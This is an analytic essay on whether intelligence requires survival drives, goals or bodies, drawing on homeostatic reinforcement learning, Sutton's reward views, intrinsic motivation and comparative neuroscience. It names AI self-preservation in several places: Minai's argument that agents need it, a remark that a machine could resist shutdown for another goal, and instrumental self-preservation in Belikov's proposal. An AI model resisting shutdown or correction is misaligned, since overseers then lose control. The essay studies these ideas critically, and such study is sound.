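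The paper's pseudocode gives some reason to expect this. Man and colleagues write that a network that misidentifies a digit may also mispredict what the digit will do to it, so the network benefits from accuracy. But in the pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on the label the network gives it, not on its true label. A network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 tries a higher rate and adopts it if the trial goes well, so the mistake itself does no damage. If the program they ran works the same way, the digits only determine which direction the network tries next, much as a coin flip would.

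The network also evaluates its options by how well it recognises digits, the task its designers gave it, so it regulates its learning rate to serve that task. The experiment is good evidence that a learner in a fast-changing environment benefits from adjusting how it learns, but it does not give the machine a goal of its own in the way Man and Damasio had hoped.

### Simulated bodies with appetites

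Other researchers have used Keramati and Gutkin's reward to train neural networks that control whole bodies. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compared several definitions of a homeostatic reward and found that the change in drive worked best. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) then gave a simulated four-legged animal stores of two imaginary nutrients, red and blue, which ran down steadily in the basic version. Red and blue balls of food lay around a walled field. Twenty times a second, the network set the force at each of eight joints, using information about the animal's posture, the nearest food and the two nutrient levels. The animal died if either nutrient went too far above or below its set point.

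The artificial animal learned to walk and to reach food because it would run out of nutrients if it stood still. Nobody programmed it to walk or rewarded it for reaching food. It also learned to choose food according to what it lacked. When the only food available had the wrong balance of nutrients, animals with different simulated metabolisms compromised in different ways, matching three patterns known from locusts.

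It is hard to say how much of this depended on having needs. The reward also included small penalties for tilting and for effort, to make training easier. The experiment had no control animal rewarded simply for eating, and such an animal might have learned to walk just as well.

One failure occurred during testing, when every ball contained the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour. When that mixture was mostly red, some animals took in more red than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues think that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, even though these now gave them mostly red. A drive makes a machine adaptable only if the machine is still learning, and these animals' networks had stopped learning when training ended, so their need for blue could not change their habits.

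Some recent work aims at more general abilities. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that simulated foragers plan ahead when resources are sparse. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) highlights a study in which each need had its own learner and the learners competed to choose the next action, which seemed to make agents more efficient in complex environments. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents can keep acquiring skills from bodily motivation alone. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* suggests, without testing the idea, that homeostasis could lead agents to form internal models of the world. The foraging results are the easiest to interpret and the least surprising, because a forager's task is to satisfy its needs and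 a reward based on those needs is bound to suit it.

### Needs that include someone else's

A machine that put its own survival first might be dangerous to people. Man and Damasio propose empathy as a safeguard, because they expect a robot that shares the feelings of others to treat them well. Yoshida and Man's experiments test a very simple version of this idea and also show what an agent does not learn from its own needs.

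In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and its partner cannot reach any. At each step the first agent either eats or passes food to the partner. A well-fed agent has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry at each step, and it then stays hungry until it gets food. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends. The first agent's reward is the fall in its own drive. In some versions it can also observe whether its partner is hungry. In others, the partner's drive counts towards its own at half weight:

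D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Agents that had only their own drive rarely shared, and letting them observe the partner's hunger made almost no difference. Agents with the combined drive learned to share, and their runs lasted much longer. Those that could not observe the partner passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry, while those that could were more likely to pass it when the partner was hungry.

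Yoshida and Man found the same difference when the first agent had to carry food along a track, and again when both agents roamed a field. In the field, an agent that ran low on energy could no longer move, so it was vulnerable in their sense. In one run, an agent with a combined drive collected food and brought it to a partner that had stopped moving.

If an agent's partner starved, the run ended for both of them, so an agent that valued its own survival would have had a selfish reason to feed its partner. But the reward depended only on the agent's own hunger and included no penalty for the end of a run. The agents that did not share had therefore learned to relieve their hunger without learning to survive.

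*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes an experiment in which the first agent could no longer read its partner's internal state directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", five numbers calculated from its internal state. The first agent learned to infer its own states from its expressions, then applied the same method to its partner. On the track, pairs with combined drives lasted between about 2,100 and 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 when the first agent could only observe. The method relies on both agents having the same expressions for the same states, which would not be true of a robot and a person. Agents with combined drives also lasted well over 1,000 steps when their method of reading expressions was random and untrained, and Yoshida and Man cannot yet explain why.

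The experimenters wrote concern for others into these agents' drives and chose its weight. None of the agents developed this concern by looking after itself. The experimenters could equally have added the partner's welfare to the reward of an agent with no needs. The results support the view that an agent with information about another's need will help only if meeting that need is part of its goal.

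### Survival without a reward

In the experiments on foraging and sharing, a designer turned needs into a number for the learner to maximise. Shkolnikov (2026) used no such number in *Artificial Id*. He simulated a body moving around a virtual Petri dish. Its controller was a very small program, with just twenty adjustable parameters in most tests. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When that lifetime runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the same body. The controller gets no reward and cannot observe how much time it has left. Controllers that keep the body near food last longer and leave more copies.

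In the first world, a built-in command already pushed the body roughly towards the food. Selection favoured controllers that added a steady backward push, which needed no sensory input, kept the body from turning and left it just inside the feeding zone. A steering program that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better, so selection had found an easy exploit and missed a better solution.

Shkolnikov then made the built-in command rely on out-of-date information, so that a constant push no longer worked well. The best one kept the body in the feeding zone for 40.5 per cent of the time. The controllers that evolved there followed the local signal from the food and reached 68, 74 and 86 per cent in three runs, against 67 per cent for the handwritten program. In a further test, he reversed left and right in the food signal halfway through. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the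 food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Populations in which the size of mutations could evolve recovered to above 40.5 per cent in all three runs. Those with mutations of a fixed size recovered less reliably, and some hardly recovered at all.

This experiment comes closer than the others to how life acquired its drives. It supports the earlier point about bacteria, that selection can determine what is relevant without any individual caring about it. But its evidence about drives is limited, because no single controller learned anything or tried to stay alive. The population improved as controllers that did badly died out. Shkolnikov says that his results do not establish planning, tool use, or self-preservation by an individual controller.

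Shkolnikov's larger proposal is to combine a drive of this kind, which he calls an artificial id, with a language model. The id would influence whether the system continued with a task, dropped it or took up another, and the model would work out how to do the task. He has not tested the combination. The proposal assumes that a language model without such a drive can already reason generally. If he is right, a drive could give an intelligent system direction over long periods, but the system's intelligence would come from the language model.

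### From useful to necessary

If every missing comparison had favoured the machine with needs, the experiments would show that needs help a network cope with rapidly changing labels, or help an agent forage. That would support the design claim for those tasks. To support the claim of necessity, researchers would have to find a substantial class of tasks that no system without needs could do, however they built it. Digit recognition is not in that class, since the network without needs was more accurate when the labels stayed the same.

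A fairer test of the design claim would use two systems of the same size, with the same training and the same freedom to adjust how they learn. Only one would have a vulnerable body, and researchers would compare them on tasks unrelated to looking after it. If the vulnerable system did better at mathematics, for example, Man and Damasio would have evidence that higher cognition can develop from homeostasis in machines too. None of these experiments tested for that kind of transfer.

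Even then, the need for survival might not have made the difference. A learner must have some way to tell better outcomes from worse ones, and a need is one source of that standard. The four-legged animal learned from the state of its nutrients. The digit network also learned, but it judged its options by how many images it got right, which had nothing to do with staying alive.

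## The view that intelligence needs goals but not survival

On the goal view, a general intelligence could learn the way a chess program does, from results that don't affect whether it continues to exist. Richard Sutton, the best-known defender of this view, arrived at it by thinking about animals.

In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that a system without goals is merely behaving. He also thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on the surface. But when Patel asked what a general AI should be rewarded for, Sutton replied that "the reward function is arbitrary". In chess the reward is for winning, while for a squirrel it might have to do with getting nuts.

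These statements fit together because Sutton wants to copy how a squirrel learns, and what it wants is a separate matter.

### Learning like a squirrel

Sutton's agent has four parts. *Perception* turns the stream of sensations into a sense of the present situation, and the *policy* picks an action for that situation. The *value function* rates how well things are going with a number that forecasts future reward. The *world model* predicts the effects of the agent's possible actions.

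The value function lets the agent learn when the reward is far away. A chess player gets the reward only at the end of the game, but has to learn which earlier moves were good. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, then takes a bishop and raises the estimate to 70 per cent. This increase immediately reinforces the moves that led to the capture. Researchers call this *temporal-difference learning*. Sutton thinks the same process keeps someone going through ten years of building a company, because each sign of progress raises their estimate of the chance of success.

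The agent can improve its world model after every action by comparing what happened with what it predicted, whether or not it received any reward. Patel wondered how reward, a single number, could carry enough information to teach an agent everything it needs, and Sutton answered that most of the learning comes from sensations other than reward. Reward is a small but crucial part of what the agent learns about.

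Nothing in this design refers to hunger or death, so it could serve a chess player's reward as well as a squirrel's.

Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon. People who hunt seals in the Arctic depend on a long series of techniques that nobody could work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, replied to Sutton that animals also inherit much from evolution before they learn anything. Both objections are reasonable, and they suggest that a squirrel's way of learning accounts for less of intelligence than Sutton thinks. But they point to culture and inherited knowledge, neither of which has to come with a drive to survive.

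Sutton has since started a company to build such an agent. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company. Sutton still describes a goal as central to intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with him and his co-founder, and calls animal learning "a source of inspiration but not constraint". He now estimates that the skilled use of language is 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence, which is more than a thin layer. His main complaint there about language models is that their weights, the internal numbers set in training, stop changing once people start to use them. Continuing to learn is a separate requirement from having a goal, since a thermostat has a goal but learns nothing.

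### Whether reward is enough

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), the boldest statement of the goal view. It proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence can be understood as a means of getting more reward. A squirrel trying to keep its hunger down has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are, and bluff about their location so that other squirrels don't steal them. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability.

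Their second example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, is more useful here because the reward does nothing for the robot's survival. To do really well, the robot must tell clean dishes from dirty ones, handle them, follow conversations well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade young children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues argue that many other rewards would lead to much the same abilities, so the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal".

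This also shows the limits of Sutton's word "arbitrary". A robot rewarded for standing still would never need to learn anything. The reward has to be hard to get, in a world where getting it takes many skills. Survival in the wild meets that condition, and keeping a house full of children clean might too.

The main evidence in the article is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had mostly treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from the final result, discovered new opening sequences and played safe when it was ahead. The same method worked for chess and for shogi, a Japanese board game. So a reward unrelated to survival can produce a wide set of skills that work together. But Go is a small world in Savage's sense, with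 fixed rules and a definite result, and the kitchen robot is still a thought experiment.

Silver and colleagues also concede that an animal or machine cannot learn everything by trial and error. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn what lions do. Reward could still explain why gazelles are born with that knowledge, but an engineer would need another way to put it into a machine.

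Herbert Roitblat, whose list of abilities Jaeger used to define general intelligence, calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He has a point, because one can imagine a reward to fit any behaviour, such as a reward for grammatical sentences if a program produces them. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and make the stronger claim that abilities such as language would arise from a reward that has nothing specifically to do with them. That claim would be in serious doubt if engineers trained robots that were very capable learners on cleanliness alone, in homes full of talking people, and the robots never made any use of what people said. Roitblat is right, though, that Silver and colleagues mostly show that their examples are consistent with the hypothesis, which is weak support.

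Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, compares Silver and colleagues' hypothesis to radical behaviourism and to *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person in economics who always maximises his own gain. He doubts that maximising reward can explain knowledge, language or social intelligence. If he is right, the hypothesis is a poor theory of people, but that would not by itself show that a machine needs survival drives. A theory built entirely on hunger and fear would also fail to explain much of the same behaviour.

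A narrower criticism concerns the word "reward". Silver and colleagues use it to mean a single number, which they think can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this and argues for agents that keep a separate score for each objective. Berridge's salt-depleted rats, which rushed to a lever they had previously shrunk from, show why the difference might matter. If each rat had stored only a single negative value for the lever, it would have had to taste the salt again before that value changed. An agent that keeps several scores, or can recalculate what an outcome is worth, adapts faster when its priorities change. It still has goals, so this criticism would improve the goal view more than damage it.

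### Motivation without a body

Ma and Narayanan try to answer a further question, whether something can have goals without a body. They break intelligence into four properties: motivation, prediction, understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that anything with all four would satisfy five well-known definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. Then they ask what each property requires.

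Prediction requires the least, because a language model can predict text very well from statistical patterns alone. Motivation, understanding causes and learning from experience all need what Ma and Narayanan call *grounding*, which means that an agent's symbols have a consistent connection to something outside them. Motivation needs it because prediction alone does not rank outcomes. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs a way to value outcomes and a way to find better ones. The outside world could be the internet or a computer's file system, as long as it responds consistently to the agent's actions. Ma and Narayanan therefore conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body.

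Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model that works online and can write files, run programs and build its own tools. A cooperative person gives it a goal, such as making a certain amount of money by a certain date. The person also makes bank transfers and gets past websites that block bots, but only on the model's instructions. The model might sell code fixes or small programs, compare what each line of work earns, and put more effort into the most profitable one. It would not care about the money, but Ma and Narayanan think it could still be intelligent, because they consider caring and the ability to invent new goals to be features of human intelligence in particular.

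A defender of the survival view could point to the assumption, made in a footnote, that computing power and energy cost the agent practically nothing. Because the example leaves out needs, it can't show how an agent would cope with them. But it would be easy to put the costs back. The agent would then have to earn enough to pay for its computing, and it would plan for that expense as any business does. This would make the task harder without obviously requiring a different kind of mind.

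A bigger weakness is that the argument gets motivation from its definitions. At least two of the five mention goals or purposes, and Ma and Narayanan read motivation into the rest. They make a good case that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body, but their case that it needs a goal is therefore weaker.

### Why evolution does not simply reward survival

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto used simulations to show why evolution would often favor rewards for something other than survival. They distinguished *fitness*, the evolutionary measure of a whole life's success, from reward, the signal an individual learns from. They then tested many reward functions on the same simple learner and kept those that led to the highest fitness.

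In one experiment, the learner lived in a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness depended on how much it ate. In one version, food appeared in the boxes only during the second half of its life. A learner rewarded only for eating had no reason to touch the boxes until then. The best reward functions also rewarded opening the boxes. Learners with these rewards spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which would look like play to an observer, and they already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

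In another experiment, the learner could eat only when it was not thirsty. Fitness again depended only on food, but the best rewards also penalized thirst, because a learner with limited time and memory would otherwise be slow to learn that drinking makes eating possible.

These are tiny worlds, and the experimenters did the selecting themselves. Still, the logic applies to real animals. Evolution favors animals that leave more descendants, but an animal that had to wait for descendants before it could learn anything would learn too late. It does better with rewards for sweetness, warmth, company and play. A supporter of the survival view can correctly reply that survival and reproduction selected all these rewards. In the simulations, though, "fitness" was just a score the experimenters had picked. If they had scored the learner on how many boxes it stacked, the same search would have found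 rewards that made it good at stacking.

### Curiosity and its failures

The reward for opening empty boxes suited one world. Researchers have also looked for intrinsic rewards that would be useful in almost any world, since an agent that explores and practises will be better prepared for whatever goal comes later. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026), a research agenda, compares the main candidates and describes how each goes wrong.

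The simplest form of curiosity rewards surprise. The agent predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of its error:

r = | what happened − what the agent predicted |

Rewarding an agent for surprise sends it towards things it doesn't yet understand, but also towards things nobody could understand. If a television in the room shows random static, every new frame is a surprise, and the agent may watch it forever. One remedy is to train a second network to infer which action the agent took from the situations before and after it. The static doesn't help with this task, because the agent's actions don't affect it. If the agent measures surprise only in the features this network uses, the static mostly stops attracting it.

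Another remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which the agent's predictions improve:

r = error before learning − error after learning

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reducing its prediction error, and its errors in predicting a new toy are 10, 6, 3, 2 and 2. Its rewards are then 4, 3, 1 and 0, so it stops exploring the toy. If it watches static instead, its error stays at about 10 however long it watches, so its reward is about 0 from the start. Rewarding learning progress therefore steers an agent away from things that are too easy or impossible to learn.

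Sutton wants something like this in his own agents, and said in the 2025 interview that part of the reward should be for understanding the environment better. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview for the Chinese news outlet Yicai (金, 2026), he gives the example of a baby who plays with a toy until there is nothing more to learn from it, then gets bored and crawls to the next one. He thinks an agent that could measure its own learning and treat it as a reward would be a major advance.

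Rewarding learning progress also has problems. The reward runs out once the agent has learned everything it can. And a neural network often loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new, so an agent could keep earning reward by relearning the same thing.

*Empowerment* rewards control. It measures how much an agent's choice of action can determine what happens next:

empowerment = the largest possible value of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

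Here S′ is the next situation, A is the action, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different things could happen next. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did, and subtracting it removes the uncertainty the agent does not control. The difference depends on how the agent chooses its actions, and empowerment is the largest difference it can achieve from its current situation.

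Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid. In the middle, its four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, leaving three possible outcomes, including staying put, and its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. An agent seeking empowerment would therefore move towards the middle. Static on a screen adds nothing to its empowerment, because the frames are equally unpredictable whatever the agent does.

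But if the grid also has a dial that the agent can set to any of 16 positions in one move, the agent will stay at the dial and keep turning it, because the dial is worth 4 bits, twice as much as the best square. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. Two agents can get stuck in a similar way. If one sends random messages and the other always echoes them, the first has perfect control over what it hears next, and neither ever has to say anything useful.

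Empowerment can also miss control that takes more than one step. Suppose a lamp comes on only if an agent's first and second button presses are different. If the agent presses at random, neither press alone predicts whether the lamp will come on, so a measure based on single actions gives 0 bits. The two presses together determine the lamp's state, which is worth 1 bit. Measuring longer sequences of actions solves this, but the calculation quickly becomes very hard in a complicated world.

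Belikov suspects that changing the agent's reward won't stop camping, and that the environment has to change instead. People eventually stop playing computer games because they have to eat, so he proposes a simulated world of predators and prey in which every action uses energy. As energy runs low, the agent's movements become weaker and less accurate. Food restores energy but isn't directly rewarded. An agent that seeks control should then learn to feed itself, because it controls its movements less well when it is hungry.

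This idea supports the survival view more than any other in this section. If Belikov is right, an agent driven by curiosity alone tends to get stuck, and something like a metabolism would get it moving again, which would favour engineered needs. However, he has not yet run the experiment, and he suggests other ways to interrupt an agent, such as rivals who interfere with its toys or a world that keeps changing. A person who keeps setting it new tasks might work as well. The agent in his proposal also values energy only as a means to something else, so its interest in staying alive would be instrumental self-preservation.

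### Choosing the drives of a brain-like machine

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, applies a similar idea to the whole brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely set by genes. It produces hunger, pain, the liking for sweet things and other innate reactions that signal to the learning subsystem what is good and bad.

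Byrnes expects that engineers who copied the brain's way of learning would write their own steering subsystem. He sorts what they could put in it into three groups: whatever general intelligence needs, such as curiosity; everything else in the human version, such as the drives behind kindness; and drives that no animal has ever had, such as a desire to see a bank balance go up. He thinks a machine with curiosity and an interest in bank balances, but no hunger or fear of death, could be as intelligent as a person. He considers this a danger, because such a machine would lack human kindness unless somebody worked out how to build it in.

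Byrnes's division between inherited and learned parts of the brain fits some of the evidence on hunger. Kim and colleagues separated need from motivation in cells of the hypothalamus, where Byrnes would expect to find such cells. But many neuroscientists would divide the brain less sharply, and nobody has built a machine of this kind.

It is also uncertain how many drives belong in the first group. A baby who takes no interest in faces or voices will have trouble learning to talk, however good its cortex. Much of what innate drives do is direct attention to things worth learning about, and an engineer who removed too many of them might build a machine that learned very little. This would support the survival view only if the indispensable drives were the ones that keep the body alive, and an interest in voices is not one of those.

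### How little a goal can be

A thermostat has a goal under the test that Sutton took from Dennett, so the claim that intelligence needs goals may seem to rule out hardly anything. One could even say that a stone has the goal of lying still, since a reward for lying still would fit its behaviour perfectly.

The stone fails Dennett's test because attributing goals to it does not help anyone predict what it will do. The thermostat passes, and defenders of the goal view can accept this because they claim only that a goal is necessary for intelligence. A thermostat measures one quantity and has one response. If someone opens a window, it cannot close the window or learn to expect the draught tomorrow. It lacks the ability to reach its goal by different means when circumstances change, which is the ability that McCarthy's and Legg and Hutter's definitions measure.

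This answer makes the goal view a rather weak claim, because almost any system we would call intelligent has a goal in the thermostat's sense. Sutton needs a stronger sense for his argument against language models. When Patel suggested that a model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal, because predicting the tokens does not influence them. Dennett's test doesn't require that influence. If the best way to anticipate a system is to assume that it will make the most accurate prediction it can, then accurate prediction is its goal. Sutton can either accept Dennett's test and grant that language models have goals, or require that a goal involve changing the world and explain why intelligence depends on that. His reason for the requirement is that an agent that never acts cannot find out whether it was right about the consequences of acting. This is a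 good argument for letting machines act and learn, but a system could learn much about those consequences from records of what happened when others acted.

### Whose goals they have to be

Minai argues in *Position Paper* (2025) that a goal supplied by someone else is not enough. He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf", and he thinks the agent's drives must form a hierarchy that rests on a few basic ones, notably self-preservation. He says an agent without curiosity, a sense of self-preservation and goals of its own could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world. Even a robot waiter would need to motivate itself, or it would make bad choices and keep asking for instructions.

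In the waiter example, a good waiter notices that a customer has dropped a fork and brings another before anyone asks. That goal follows from the general one of looking after the customers, which the restaurant supplied. Minai allows that a person may specify the ultimate goal while the agent works out the smaller goals and the means. In Sutton's current design, the agent would likewise set its own subproblems and learn a skill for solving each one, while the reward that guides all this would still come from outside, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), a Chinese report on a talk he gave in July. Sutton thinks a working version may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

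People often pursue other people's goals without becoming less intelligent. A defence lawyer may build a brilliant case for a client she dislikes. She has her own reasons for taking the job, including the need to earn a living, but she uses the client's goal and her knowledge of juries, rather than those reasons, to find an argument that will persuade the jury.

Self-preservation can also be one of the smaller goals that serve a larger one. A kitchen robot that sets itself on fire can't keep cleaning, so a robot that understood this would avoid flames in order to do its job. But agents don't automatically learn to preserve themselves. The simulated agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments learned to relieve their hunger but not to keep their partners alive, even though their own survival depended on it. An agent has to be able to recognize that being destroyed would end its future reward,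 and in a dangerous place it might be destroyed before it learns this. A built-in fear would be useful there, as it is to the newborn gazelle. An engineer could provide one, or could let the robot make its early mistakes in a simulation.

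## The argument that intelligence has several routes

Engineers often have options that evolution did not, such as letting a robot make its early mistakes in a simulation. Similarly, according to the several-routes argument, evolution produced intelligence through hunger, fear and other drives, but a different process might produce it without them.

The idea predates the machines people now apply it to. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". According to Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman set out the task of describing that structure and thought it would require several disciplines. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in this space the minds that have arisen on earth, any that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of artificial intelligence people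 might build.

We can easily imagine intelligent things without drives and mark out a region for them in Sloman's space, but it is much harder to know whether any could exist. People have offered three arguments that they could, based on the ancestry of animals, a comparison with flight, and an actual example.

### What animals inherited

The argument from ancestry is the most modest.

1. Every animal we know to be intelligent descends from ancestors that already had drives.
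2. Natural selection removed animals that failed to eat, drink or avoid danger, however clever they were.
3. So intelligent animals would all have drives even if intelligence did not require them.
4. So the fact that they all have drives is no evidence that intelligence requires them.

The reasoning is sound. Every intelligent animal would have drives if intelligence required them, but would almost certainly have them even if it didn't, because an animal without drives would starve. Finding drives in every intelligent animal therefore does little to show whether intelligence requires them. Every intelligent animal also has DNA, for much the same reason, and few people conclude that an intelligent machine would need it.

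The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compared intelligence to horns, claws and flight, which help animals survive. Horns are useful in a fight but don't create the wish to fight, and LeCun and Zador think intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate either. They suggest that people connect intelligence with dominance because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence was the key to social dominance and so to having offspring. The connection might seem less obvious if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance.

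The elephants are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance, but not that it can exist without a drive to survive, since they still get hungry. LeCun and Zador deal with survival separately, pointing out that AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". That explains why a machine might lack the instinct, but a defender of the survival view would say that such a machine could never become generally intelligent, and LeCun and Zador give no argument against this. Although they separate intelligence from survival, they still tie it to goals by defining it as an ability to gain and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal".

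Their main conclusion was that machines are unlikely to take over by accident. That does not follow from the lack of a survival instinct, since a machine could resist shutdown to achieve some other goal.

The argument from ancestry doesn't show that intelligence can exist without biological drives. Someone who has only ever eaten bread made with yeast can't infer from that whether bread requires yeast. The argument also doesn't answer the more careful defenders of the survival view, such as Jaeger and Di Paolo, who argue from what an organism is rather than from a count of animals.

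### Feathers and lift

The comparison with flight is supposed to go further, by showing that the same ability can have very different mechanisms.

1. Birds fly by flapping feathered wings.
2. Aeroplanes fly with no feathers and no flapping, because flight depends on physical principles that more than one mechanism can exploit.
3. Intelligence is also an ability, and different mechanisms, produced by different kinds of optimisation, might provide it.
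4. So a machine could be intelligent without the features that animals happen to have, including drives.

Banerjee (2025) points out in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* that human thought reflects slow neurons, a limited memory and a body that has to budget its energy, and he asks why engineers should keep the resulting quirks. His examples of machines that succeed in nonhuman ways include AlphaGo, which found new strategies in Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These examples show that a machine can solve a hard problem without imitating a person. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because AlphaFold can't do much besides predict the shapes of molecules.

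Banerjee concedes that the comparison with flight may mislead. Physicists understand the laws that constrain flight, he writes, whereas intelligence is more closely tied to goals, values and contexts. He is thinking mainly of our wish for machines that are safe and fair as well as effective, but his concession also exposes the argument's weak point. Aircraft can fly without feathers, but they need lift, which their wings generate as a gull's do, by pushing air downwards. We know which of these features is essential because we have a theory of aerodynamics. Nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence, so the comparison doesn't establish whether intelligence needs motivation, as flight needs lift, or can do without it, as aircraft do without feathers.

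A hot-air balloon flies without wings because it weighs less than the air it displaces. The gull, the airliner and the balloon share an upward force that balances their weight. The more kinds of flyer we include, the more abstract the common requirement becomes.

The claim that intelligence requires motivation also becomes more plausible as it becomes more abstract. Hardly anyone thinks that intelligence requires hunger for food in particular. It is more plausible that it requires needs of some kind, and more plausible still that it requires goals, or at least some standard for judging results. But an exam marking scheme would meet a requirement that abstract, and it is nothing like a biological drive.

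Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, found the same ambiguity in claims that intelligence requires emotions. The claim is a truism if "emotion" covers all goals and preferences, because nothing acts without a motive or chooses without a preference. Sloman thinks the claim is false if "emotion" means one mental process disrupting another, as when panic interrupts a plan. He thinks such emotions often get in the way of sensible decisions. People can make the same mistake with "drive" by showing that an intelligent agent must prefer some things to others and then concluding that it needs something like hunger.

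Sloman also warns against confusing what intelligence requires with what accompanies it. In 1981 he and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources, in a world that changes quickly, would need mechanisms that could interrupt whatever it was doing, and that these mechanisms would make emotional states possible. Many readers took this to mean that intelligence requires emotions, but a by-product of a necessary mechanism may contribute nothing to intelligence itself. An aircraft wing that produces lift, for example, also leaves swirling air behind its tip, which does not help to hold the aircraft up. If every intelligent machine turned out to have something like a drive, researchers would still have to find out whether the drive contributed to the machine's intelligence.

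The comparison with flight also assumes that intelligence is a single ability that different mechanisms can produce. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls people who believe this realists. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular creature and setting, with no common measure. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well in a featureless desert but would work very badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem of planning a path in different ways, while a pluralist would say that they have different problems and only an outside observer describes both as path planning.

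The several-routes view depends on a good deal of realism, despite sounding pluralist, because different routes can lead to intelligence only if there is something they all lead to. If a crow, a person and a language model had nothing in common that deserved to be called intelligence, the model could not be a counterexample to any claim about what intelligence requires. Thorough pluralism also makes every surviving species intelligent in its own niche, much as Bruiger's definition does, so the word stops being useful. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. McCarthy's definition and Legg and Hutter's are more helpful here because they specify what a system must be able to achieve but not how.

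### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Intelligence has evolved by more than one path. Ravens plan ahead, crows use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a bird's may weigh only 10, but the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* that the two animals can do much the same things. Birds have nothing that looks like the neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the mammalian brain that supports reasoning, so early anatomists assumed that most bird behaviour was reflex.

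In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in a part of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge, which has no neat layers, and found circuits resembling those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor, a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different areas of the embryonic brain, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

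Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Fernando García-Moreno and his team followed brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos through several stages of development. The adult circuits looked very similar but formed at different times, in a different order and in different places. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues compared bird, lizard and mouse brains and found that similar circuits contained different types of neuron. Together these results are strong evidence that birds and mammals evolved the circuits independently, though not entirely from scratch. In a third study, Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that influences how these regions develop.

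Octopuses are a more extreme case, because their intelligence evolved independently of ours and their brains have little in common with ours beyond being made of neurons. Yet octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and escape from aquarium tanks. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, and that outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west".

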